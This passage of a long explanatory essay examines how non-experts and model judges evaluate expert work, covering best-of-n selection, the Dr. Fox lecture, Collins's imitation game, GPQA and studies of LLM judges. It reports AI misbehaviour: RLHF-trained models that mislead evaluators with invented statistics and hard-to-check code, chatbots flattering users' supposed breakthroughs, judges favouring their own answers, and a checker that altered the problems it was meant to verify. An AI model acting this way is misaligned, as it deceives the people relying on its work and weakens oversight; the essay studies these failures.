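|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

A judge with *r* = 0.3 needs about 1,000 drafts to gain what a judge with *r* = 0.9 gains from four. The weaker judge also overestimates the draft it picks by more: 1.2 standard deviations when choosing from 16 drafts, and 2.3 when choosing from 1,000.

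In this calculation, the weaker judge still gains something by selecting. But it assumes that how good a draft looks is related to how good it is in the same way however strict the judge is, which may not be true. Someone who rejects drafts until one is completely convincing may end up with the one whose mistake is best hidden.

### Training on human approval

Developers do something similar on a large scale when they train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training on people's ratings. People rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the model to produce answers that this program scores highly. If raters approve of some wrong answers, training can make such answers more common too.

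Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models mislead people even when nobody intends them to. They used two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems.

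Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers to the reading questions. They had three minutes each and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Wen and his co-authors already had the right answers from people who had worked without a time limit.

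| What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judging errors, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted approval on the same reading task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Predicted preferences of general chatbot users | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Passing the two simplest tests of a program | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time when choosing between two verdicts, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

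Training made the models' wrong answers harder to spot. Before training, a model might start out defending answer A and end up defending answer B, which evaluators noticed. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and it invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. The trained models' programs were also harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

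The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their errors. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people. A detector that reads a model's internal activity did little better than guessing on these programs, although it had caught deliberately sabotaged code with near-perfect accuracy in earlier work.

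The models in this experiment were tiny by the standards of late 2026, and the evaluators had only three minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, which takes perhaps 15. The programming task used passing the two simplest tests as a proxy for human approval, though this matched human verdicts almost as well as the humans matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The experiment shows that ordinary training can make wrong answers more convincing, but the size of the effect in current models could be quite different.

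Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. These models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. Developers can therefore avoid much of the problem when they can check answers automatically, as they can for code with thorough tests. The problem is harder to avoid for literature reviews, where developers may have only evaluators' approval to train on.

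*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a later paper, looks at training that openly aims at persuasion and audits conversations by small models for 11 improper strategies. False information, misrepresentation and posing as an authority are among the six that the models used most. A larger model did the auditing. Doctoral students in computer science checked its verdicts on 30 conversations and agreed with 95% of them. Because this training rewards persuasion, the study is weaker evidence about ordinary training than the work of Wen and his co-authors, who tested whether models come to mislead people when nobody rewards persuasion as such. But it does show that informed readers looking for these tactics can usually agree with the auditing model on where they are.

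### The Dr. Fox lecture

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly reported on a lecture by "Dr. Fox", a distinguished-looking actor with an invented biography. He spoke for an hour on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", about which he knew nothing, and took questions for half an hour. He used double talk, invented words, contradictions and jokes. Armstrong recounts that the 55 listeners were psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators. They found the talk clear and stimulating, and none of them realised it was nonsense.

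The lecture shows less than people often claim. The questionnaire asked whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject, used enough examples and stimulated the listener's thinking. A commenter on *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, a LessWrong post, objected that a talk could do most of this and still be nonsense. Nobody asked the audience whether they had understood the lecture. Some listeners complained that it was too intellectual or left out relevant examples, which may have been a polite way of saying they hadn't understood it.

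Ware and Williams (1974) followed up with an experiment, *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*. They had the same actor record six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. There were three versions, with 26, 14 or 4 substantive points, and he delivered each one once with energy and humor and once without. Each of the 207 students watched one lecture, rated it and took a 26-question test.

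| Lecture | Average rating | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| Lively, 26 points | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Lively, 14 points | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Lively, 4 points | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Dull, 26 points | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Dull, 14 points | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Dull, 4 points | 34.4 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was lively, ratings didn't differ significantly between 26 points and four. The students were better at noticing content when the lecturer was dull. But charm also raised test scores, and students who saw the lively lecture with four points did as well as those who saw the dull one with 26. So they weren't simply wrong to value it. (The lively lecturer may have taught them more, or may just have made them try harder on the test.)

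Forty years after the original study, Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed students the same footage. In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), every sample of students again rated the lecture highly. Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, reports that the ratings stayed high even when the researchers removed the flattering introduction or showed the lecture to graduate students who had studied game theory. But when Peer and Babad asked the students whether they had learned anything, nearly all said no.

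This means people can enjoy a talk and still recognize, if asked, that they learned nothing from it. That helps them detect nonsense, but flawed reports from language models are seldom nonsense. Someone who reads a mostly accurate medical report with one wrong dose has learned a good deal and would rightly say so, so asking whether they learned anything would not reveal the error.

Kurtz reports that the physicist Mikhail Simkin wrote to 70 authors who had cited the 1973 paper. Of the 48 who replied, five had watched the lecture. Babad admitted that he had cited the paper before seeing the footage, which changed his mind about the research.

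### The sociologist who passed as a physicist

Unlike Dr. Fox, who knew nothing about his subject, the Cardiff University sociologist Harry Collins knew a great deal about gravitational waves, the tiny ripples in space that physicists detect with sensitive instruments. He had spent years among the physicists who look for them, but he couldn't do their calculations or help build their instruments.

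Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call what he had *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk and reason about a specialty as its members do. They contrast it with *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work. On their account, a person can learn to understand a practice by talking at length with the people who do it, but this understanding fades without regular contact.

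In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) tested whether he could pass as a gravitational-wave physicist. One physicist in the field set seven technical questions, which Collins and a second physicist answered. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers and had to say which were Collins's. Seven couldn't tell, and two thought Collins was the real physicist.

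These judges were experts, so ignorance of the subject can't explain why they missed the difference. Collins insists the test wasn't a hoax, because he understood the questions. It shows that judges can't tell from good answers in conversation whether someone can also do the work. In similar tests, blind people pretended to be sighted much more successfully than sighted people pretended to be blind, because blind people hear sighted people talk all the time.

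In 2015, after several years of less contact with the field, Collins tried again with eight new questions and a wider range of people. Markers scored each answer from 1 to 4 without knowing who wrote it, so the maximum total was 32.

| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
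| Other physicists and astronomers in the department | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The specialists gave their own colleagues ten points more than they gave the social scientists who answered. The lay markers, who were social scientists with no special knowledge of the field, scored all four groups within three points of each other. They rated a social scientist's answers on gravitational-wave detectors as highly as a physicist's.

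There were only two lay markers, so the exact scores mean little. But two physicists from unrelated specialties did hardly better, so a doctorate in physics was apparently not enough to judge another branch of physics. On average they gave the real specialists 22 and everyone else 18, and one of them marked almost at random.

Specialists can tell good work from bad partly because they know one another. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) revisits an earlier study in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. One replied, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," but they all declined to pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's authors mostly cited one another, and the paper read like a familiar sort of attack on relativity.

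Very little of that is available to an outsider, and some of it isn't available to anyone when the author is a language model. A model may write one excellent report and one bad report on the same afternoon, in the same style and under the same name. (It can also be unfair. A correct paper by an unknown author in an obscure journal would have met most of the same objections.)

### Skilled people with the whole web

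The lay markers had only their own knowledge to rely on. Outsiders had far more help with GPQA, a science exam that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023 and that Humanity's Last Exam was later meant to surpass. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote four-option multiple-choice questions, and other people who had doctorates or were studying for them tried to answer.

People from the same field as the question got about 65% right, or 74% after allowing for mistakes they recognised afterwards. People from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. Guessing would give 25%, and a person who knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest would get 34%, so searching helped the people from other fields very little.

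Choosing among four finished answers is a form of judging. These outsiders were intelligent, used to research and free to look things up, yet they mostly couldn't recognise the right answer. The result somewhat overstates the problem, because the writers were trying to produce questions that a search wouldn't settle. Many claims in an ordinary expert report are easier to look up.

### Breakthroughs written with a model

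In all these cases the judge had no stake in the answer. People who have worked out a theory with a chatbot are in a worse position to judge it, because they want the theory to be right and the chatbot keeps agreeing with them.

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a September 2025 LessWrong post by eggsyntax, describes a growing number of people who believe they have made a breakthrough with a model's help. They typically haven't published in the field, which is often physics, mathematics, AI or consciousness. Over a long conversation, they have used the model to turn their idea into equations or code, and its replies have described the idea as important. Words such as "recursive", "fractal", "quantum" and "emergent" often appear. The replies may also have presented their doubts as evidence that the theory is sound.

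The model supplies the technical vocabulary and the mathematics, which the person can't check, and then also acts as the judge. Someone who gets a critical answer from a fresh model will be tempted to show it to the first one, which may well explain the criticism away. According to the post, the new model can start agreeing too, once a long discussion has made clear what the person hopes to hear.

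A commenter doubted that such people exist, since anyone able to do original research would surely notice that a whole theory was made up. The post's answer is that some ideas from language models are real, so nobody can dismiss a result just because a model helped. Liam Price's case has since supported that answer, because he was also an amateur and his solution to the Erdős problem was correct.

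Suppose that one claimed breakthrough in 100 is real (an invented figure), and that the layperson and the expert are as reliable as in the example with the 200 reports. A claim that looks good to the layperson then has a 1.1% chance of being real, and one that looks good to the expert has a 4.6% chance. A busy scientist who ignores emails claiming breakthroughs is therefore being sensible, but will also miss the one in 100 that is real.

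### Good work that looks wrong

A weak judge can also reject correct work. In his second test, on a question about what a proposed detector would gain from being underground, Collins marked the physicists' answers down because they disagreed with his own. After many inquiries, he found that his knowledge was ten years out of date. He had thought the main benefit was reducing disturbances from moving air, but physicists had since concluded that ripples in the ground mattered more.

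Wen and colleagues' results also show some of this. In the first of their three set-ups, training the model raised evaluators' error rate by 15.6 percentage points and their approval rate by 6.0. Accepting an extra wrong answer raises both rates, while rejecting an extra right one raises the error rate and lowers the approval rate. If the share of right answers stayed the same, these figures imply that for every 100 answers judged, evaluators accepted about 11 more wrong ones and rejected about five more right ones. When wrong answers are as well argued as right ones, a judge who can't tell them apart will doubt some of the right ones.

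Judges may underrate work most when it is far beyond their own knowledge. A character in Yudkowsky's *Sufficiently Advanced Sanity* imagines giving a scientist in 1900 a history of the next hundred years of science. Much of it would sound insane and be easy to argue against, and a reader who wanted to dismiss it could easily find excuses.

Experts may also have a motive to find fault. A translator or radiologist whose income and standing depend on being better than a machine has a reason to notice and remember its errors. Suppose such an expert approves only 70% of sound reports and 10% of flawed ones. Out of the same 200 reports, this expert rejects 30 sound ones and 90 flawed ones. A rejected report then has a 75% chance of being flawed, so the rejection is no more informative than a layperson's. But this expert's approval is more reliable than a fair expert's, because 88% of the approved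 reports are sound.

Blind comparison removes most of this bias, as long as the judge can't recognise a model's style. GDPval's specialists compared work blind, but evaluators for the Remote Labor Index knew which work was the model's, so they could have been harsher on it. Resentment can't explain failures such as corrupted files or videos that stopped halfway through, though.

Researchers could measure the bias by showing specialists identical work and telling half of them that a colleague made it and the other half that a model did. They would also need to compare specialists who fear for their jobs with those who don't, since people may distrust machines for other reasons. Until someone does this in a given profession, its members' motives are a reason to ask them for specific faults that another specialist can confirm, such as Schwartz's objection to the formula in his physics paper,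 which was right or wrong regardless of how he felt about AI.

### Whether jobs look easier to automate from outside

*Avoid the AI Expertise Trap* (Miessler, 2026) combines much of this in a popular claim that an AI will sound smarter the further a topic is from your expertise. If so, a job would look easier to automate the less you know about it, and programmers and lawyers would each think AI is about to replace the other. Miessler offers no evidence for the claim, but the same example can show when it should be true.

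The layperson approves 95% of sound work and 85% of flawed work, and the fair expert 95% and 20%. The table shows how much of a system's work would look good to each of them:

| Share of work that is sound | Looks good to a layperson | Looks good to an expert |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 58% |
| 80% | 93% | 80% |
| 95% | 94.5% | 91% |

The claim holds in every row, but the gap shrinks from 32 points to about three as the system improves. The layperson badly overrates the system when it is right half the time, while the expert overrates it only slightly. The expert rates the system accurately when it is right 80% of the time and underrates it above that, because even a good judge rejects some sound work, not out of resentment.

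The system nearly doubles its share of sound work, but the layperson's column rises by only 4.5 points. This layperson would have thought the job was almost automated years ago and would think the same today. They may be nearly right now, but that doesn't mean their judgement has improved.

Collins's marks fit the claim, since the lay markers gave outsiders' answers as much credit as specialists'. But they were judging finished answers, and a job involves more than its output. Someone who sees only an architect's drawings may not know about the site visits or the arguments with the planning office, and will leave them out when guessing what a machine could replace. Ignorance can also make a job look harder than it is, because Latin terms and long documents can make routine work seem profound, much as Armstrong's professors were more impressed by prose that took effort to read.

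Researchers could test this directly by asking people with different amounts of knowledge about an occupation to predict how often its specialists would accept a model's work, then checking those predictions against a blind comparison. If the claim is right, people who know less should predict higher acceptance rates. The specialists' predictions would also be worth scoring, because specialists may know their job well but be a year out of date about the models.

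## Whether another model can be the judge

A reader who can't judge a report or reach a specialist can paste it into another language model and ask whether it is any good. The second model was trained on far more medical and legal text than the reader has read, and it replies in seconds. Developers do the same on a large scale. OpenAI used a model judge to get its figure of 0.8% incorrect claims for GPT-5.2, so the faults of model judges affect some of the evidence on how reliable models are.

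### What a model judge does

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model is usually set up as a judge. The judge receives the work to be graded, criteria such as accuracy or fluency, and sometimes a reference answer believed to be correct. It may grade one answer at a time, compare two, or rank a list. It returns a score, a label or a ranking, often with an explanation.

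To test the judge, researchers have experts grade the same work and then compare the verdicts. Simply counting matches can mislead. If experts pass 90% of answers, a judge that passes everything will match them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1. The judge that passes everything gets 0, because its chance agreement is also 90%.

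Kendall's tau, a form of rank correlation, is a common way to compare two rankings. To calculate it, you count the pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, subtract the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divide by the total number of pairs. Suppose doctors rank four systems A, B, C, D and a judge ranks them A, D, C, B. The rankings agree on the three pairs that include A and disagree on the other three, so tau is (3 − 3)/6 = 0, even though both rankings put A first.

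Model judges often do well on such measures. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* and found a median kappa of 0.78 among the ten they compared on that measure. But the result can depend heavily on how agreement with experts is counted. In one study, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%.

### Doctors and models on the same questions

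The most demanding comparison, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), used 620 questions that US physicians had asked OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical AI tool, in one week of June 2026. OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 answered them all. Then 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions from their own specialties, without knowing which systems had written the answers. The answers had identical formatting and appeared in random order. For each pair, the physicians chose the better answer on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness.

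The physicians put OpenEvidence first and GPT-5.5 last on all five. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's losses exceeded its wins by 21.1. Claude's and Gemini's losses exceeded their wins by only 1.5 and 2.1 points.

Feng and colleagues then gave the same pairs to the three general-purpose models, again without names. The model judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but not on the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness. The reported correlations are averages, and they match what five rankings of four systems would give. Five such rankings contain 30 pairs, so it is possible to work out how many pairs each judge put in the physicians' order:

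| Judge | Average correlation with physicians | Pairs in the physicians' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| Panel of models | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

GPT-5.5's bias towards itself can't account for all of its disagreement with the physicians. Moving itself from last place to first would reverse three of the six pairs in a ranking, which gives a correlation of 0. Even if it did that on all five dimensions, it would reverse only 15 pairs, but it reversed 18, so it must also have disagreed with them about the other systems.

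These correlations are very coarse. Reversing a single pair changes a ranking's tau by 0.33, and the physicians hardly separated Claude from Gemini on accuracy. A judge that ordered the four systems at random would have a 37.5% chance of scoring 0.33 or better on any one dimension. The five dimensions aren't five independent tests either, because the physicians ranked the same systems first and last on each. GPT-5.5's −0.200 is about what you might see from random ordering. That is a poor result for a judge, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.5's judgement runs opposite to a doctor's.

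The physicians' verdicts also have limits. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the respondents, although the researchers had no affiliation with the company. Physicians without OpenEvidence accounts also preferred its answers. Only 1.2% of the physicians contacted completed the survey, and the median time per comparison was about two minutes, compared with over an hour in GDPval. When two physicians saw the same pair, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the dimensions and 0.09 on ease of checking. Averaging over 1,156 comparisons makes the overall ranking much steadier than one physician's verdict, which was a weak standard for any judge to match.

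The model judges had no reference answers. Feng and colleagues also set them to use minimal reasoning, and they might have done better with more reasoning.

### Where model judges agree with experts

A German benchmark from July 2026 gave much better results. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had five models fill in the missing term in 3,800 statements from medical students' flashcards. Ten physicians and nine model judges marked the answers, and all of them could see the flashcard's own answer. On the 200 questions that every physician marked, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority almost as well (kappa 0.694) as an individual physician agreed, on average, with the majority of the other nine (0.709).

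OpenAI's HealthBench helps the judge in a different way, by supplying a list of criteria written by physicians for each medical conversation. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion carries a positive or negative number of points, and the judge marks it as met or not met. One might award points for telling a patient with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance (an invented example). The judge only has to check whether the answer includes this advice. That doesn't require knowing that crushing chest pain is an emergency, because a physician supplied the medical knowledge when writing the criterion.

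*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's marks with physicians' on a sample of these criteria. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 on a measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", where 1 is perfect and tossing a coin gets about 0.5 at most. Two physicians scored only a little higher against each other, 0.756, when they marked the same 911 items for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with physician-calibrated criteria, reports 0.81 to 0.84 for its judge model.

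### What the judge was given

The German judges had an easier task than those in the clinical study. They had a reference answer, and they judged a word or short term instead of a page of advice. The five models they judged also varied widely in quality, getting between 18% and 66% of answers right, while the clinical study's judges had to choose between full answers from four strong systems.

Five of the German judges had also taken the test themselves, so it is possible to compare how well each model answered with how well it judged:

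| Model | Own answers that were right | Kappa with physicians as a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 0.595 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 56.6% | 0.541 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43.1% | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.2% | 0.444 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.8% | 0.327 |

Qwen3-4B got fewer than one in five questions right, yet as a judge it agreed with the physicians well beyond chance, presumably because it could compare each answer with the reference answer. A judge with a reference answer can mark answers it couldn't have produced. Ability still mattered, though, since the two weakest models were also the worst judges.

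Laypeople don't have a correct reference answer to give the judge for most of the work they want evaluated, since someone who already had the correct answer to their medical question, for example, wouldn't need the report.

*RubricBench* (2026) found that model judges did worse with criteria they had written themselves than with criteria people had written. Giving them more compute didn't close the gap.

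Scoring work against criteria written by experts isn't always the best method either. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had models produce work for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising attorneys' rankings had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order when they compared the pieces in pairs, but only 0.150 when they scored them against criteria. Model judges showed the same pattern. Graders can agree on whether a memo mentions the limitation period and still miss that its argument is poor.

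Pairwise comparison worked well in Yang and colleagues' study and badly in the clinical study, so the format alone doesn't explain how well a judge does. The difference in quality between the answers probably matters more. Yang and colleagues had deliberately made some versions worse, while the physicians could barely separate Claude from Gemini. To measure the effect of a reference answer, researchers would need to give the same judge the same answers with and without the reference.

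### How model judges go wrong

A much larger test of self-preference has since used the clinical study's 620 questions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer every question and then rank all eight answers. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges placed it. All eight models favored their own answers, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest. They did so whether or not they were given criteria, and even when the names were hidden. Showing the names reduced the bias by less than a tenth of a position.

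A model can still favour its own answers when it has a reference answer to judge against. In the German study, four of the five judges that had taken the test graded their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more leniently than judges from other model families graded the same answers. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, was harsher on its own.

Style probably explains some of this. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges favoured text that was predictable to them, as a model's own text tends to be. Another, simpler reason is that a model that rates a certain drug as the right treatment will recommend it when answering and approve of it when judging. Even if the model is right and the other judges are wrong, its approval looks like self-preference, because Ansari and colleagues compared each judge with other models and not with physicians. Studies cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) separate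 self-preference from correct judgement by using questions whose answers can be checked.

Length also sways judges. Ansari and colleagues describe an experiment in which long responses kept their high scores even after the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. Physicians aren't immune to length. GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons in the clinical study, and on accuracy it then lost by 23 points. When its answer was longer, it came out two points ahead, though with a wide margin of error. (A longer answer may also have more in it that is right.)

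Li and colleagues found that some model judges rewarded fluent writing despite factual errors and mistook an assertive tone for professional competence. Fluency and assertiveness also mislead laypeople, so a model judge may be little better at seeing past them than the person who consulted it. In one study of clinical summaries, some judges tracked the experts' ratings less closely than an automatic measure of text similarity did.

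Judges can also invent faults. Li and colleagues describe a prototype based on GPT-4o that was supposed to check solutions to matching problems but altered the problems instead. A layperson can't tell an invented objection from a real one and may throw out sound work because of it.

The German physicians could mark an answer "abstain" if they lacked the expertise to judge it. The typical physician did so for 2.7% of the answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of those to the hardest. The two model judges that agreed best with the physicians never abstained, so their verdicts did not show which cases to pass to a doctor.

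### Why a second judge adds so little

An obvious remedy is to ask several models and trust them when they agree. This works well only if they make different mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 would mean that one judge's error says nothing about another's. Suppose two judges each get 8% of verdicts wrong. This is what happens in 1,000 cases:

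| | Errors independent | Errors correlated at 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 846 | 888 |
| They disagree | 147 | 65 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 48 |

The first judge makes 80 errors. An independent second judge would disagree with it on about 74 of them, which would warn the reader that something was wrong. The correlated judge disagrees on only 32. When two independent judges agree, they are right 99.2% of the time. The correlated pair is right 94.9% of the time when it agrees, compared with 92% for one judge alone.

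A standard formula turns the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. With *n* judges and an average error correlation of *r*, the number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Two judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth 2/1.56, or about 1.28. Three are worth 1.41, and however many you add, the total never passes 1/0.56, or about 1.8. (The formula describes how steady the average error rate is. It doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.)

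Judges from different companies had errors about as correlated as judges from the same company. This may be because companies train their models on much the same text, though Hossain and colleagues didn't establish the cause. Adding weaker models with publicly released weights raised the equivalent number from 1.88 to 3.83, because the weaker models made different mistakes. They also made more mistakes, and the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models.

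*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar pattern when nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Together, they provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, and the best single model did about as well as the panel or better. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority opinion of 100 people, who often disagreed with each other, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings.

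In medicine, the best panel Philipp and colleagues assembled had a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for its strongest member alone. In the clinical study, the panel did worse than either Gemini or Claude. A patient who gets the same answer from three chatbots has learned much less than one who gets the same opinion from three independent doctors.

The model that wrote the work can share these blind spots too. If the author and the judge both learned an outdated treatment guideline, the judge will approve the outdated advice, and a panel may approve it unanimously.

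### Passing expert judgement to a model

If the judge is weak because it lacks knowledge, experts can try to teach it. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that builds evaluations, does this. Senior practitioners first grade examples of models' work and explain their reasoning in interviews. Staff turn the recurring reasons into written standards. Other experts apply those standards to a set of answers, and engineers adjust a model judge until its verdicts match the experts'.

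One test used the sources that models cite when answering questions about the news. The judge had to sort each source into one of six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and flag outlets under state control. Its agreement with the experts on which sources were bad reached a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for two AI coding agents that wrote their own standards.

That is a big difference, but the unaided agents may still have been capable of good judgement. The experts had decided what counted as a bad source, including anything commercial, and the agents had to guess that definition without seeing any expert labels. The comparison shows that a capable model won't arrive at a profession's standards by itself, so somebody has to supply them.

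Even the trained judge did much worse at ranking whole responses by the quality of their sourcing, where its correlation with the experts was 0.37. Goldfarb and colleagues haven't yet validated its judgement of factual accuracy, which is what a reader of an expert report would most want to know. They also say that each new field needs its own experts and standards.

Experts also have to check the finished judge. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers 45 questions for anyone using a model judge, such as how they validated their criteria and whether their test cases included hard ones. Matching human ratings isn't enough if the ratings are poor. A judge that agreed perfectly with the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment would have accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers.

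Even a flawed judge can help measure a system if experts grade a sample of answers. Suppose they grade a few hundred and find that the judge accepts 95% of sound answers and 40% of flawed ones (invented figures). If the judge then accepts 84% of a much larger batch, the share of sound answers in that batch must be (0.84 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or 80%. The judge's acceptance raises the chance that a single answer is sound from 80% to about 90%. Acceptance by the layperson in the earlier example, who accepted 85% of flawed work, would raise it to only 82%.

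This can save only a limited amount of expert work. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more capable than the model it grades can at best halve the number of expert verdicts needed for a given precision. The expert-graded sample also goes out of date. If a newer model's errors are harder to spot and the judge now accepts 70% of flawed answers, the same 84% acceptance rate means that only 56% of the answers are sound. Experts would have to grade a fresh sample to discover the change, because the judge's output would look the same as before.

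## How to judge work you could not have done

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), asks the same question about a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has no time to become an expert before choosing between them. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice can use: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, the interests that might bias them, and how often each has been right before.

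Goldman was writing about people. For a novice judging a language model, some of this evidence is much less informative, and some is easier to get.

### Agreement, credentials and interests

A second expert who agrees with the first adds nothing if they would have agreed anyway. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Once the first expert has endorsed a claim, the second one's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

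P(second agrees, if the claim is true) / P(second agrees, if the claim is false)

A guru's disciple agrees every time, whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 for a colleague who goes along with the first expert 80% of the time in either case.

The same ratio measures how much a second model's opinion should count. For the two model judges with correlated errors in the earlier example, the ratio is 96.5% divided by 60%, or about 1.6. It would be 11.5 if the second judge were equally accurate but its errors were independent of the first's.

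Credentials show that established experts were satisfied with someone's knowledge and methods. A model's nearest equivalent is a benchmark score. A medical exam can test only a small part of medicine because a student who knows that part has usually studied the rest. This inference is much weaker for a model, as GPT-5.2's very different results on office tasks and freelance projects showed.

On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs. Studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies with drug-company sponsors. A model owns no shares, but its developer decides what to train it on and which test results to publish. OpenAI ran GDPval and Microsoft ran the diagnosis study, so both were testing their own systems. (GDPval's first results put a competitor's model on top, which is reassuring.)

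Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that applying any of Goldman's tests takes expertise. For example, climate sceptics accuse climate scientists of groupthink. To assess this charge, a novice would need expert knowledge of how much scientists in that field should rely on one another. Credentials don't settle the matter either, because the sceptics' allies included Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Levy concludes that people can use the tests only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones.

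This objection is strong in long public disputes, where one side may be working hard to look like the experts. It is weaker when someone is assessing a model, because they can give it as many test questions as they like, which no expert witness would accept.

### Learning from results

Goldman thinks track record may be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge today may be obvious to everybody later. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only someone with special knowledge can assess it now, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether it is right. A novice who sees the same person get many such predictions right can infer that this person has special knowledge, without learning any astronomy.

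Chess players turn results into ratings with a formula from the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half, and the formula predicts a player's average score per game from the two ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating)/400))

After each game, a player's rating goes up if they did better than the formula predicted and down if they did worse.

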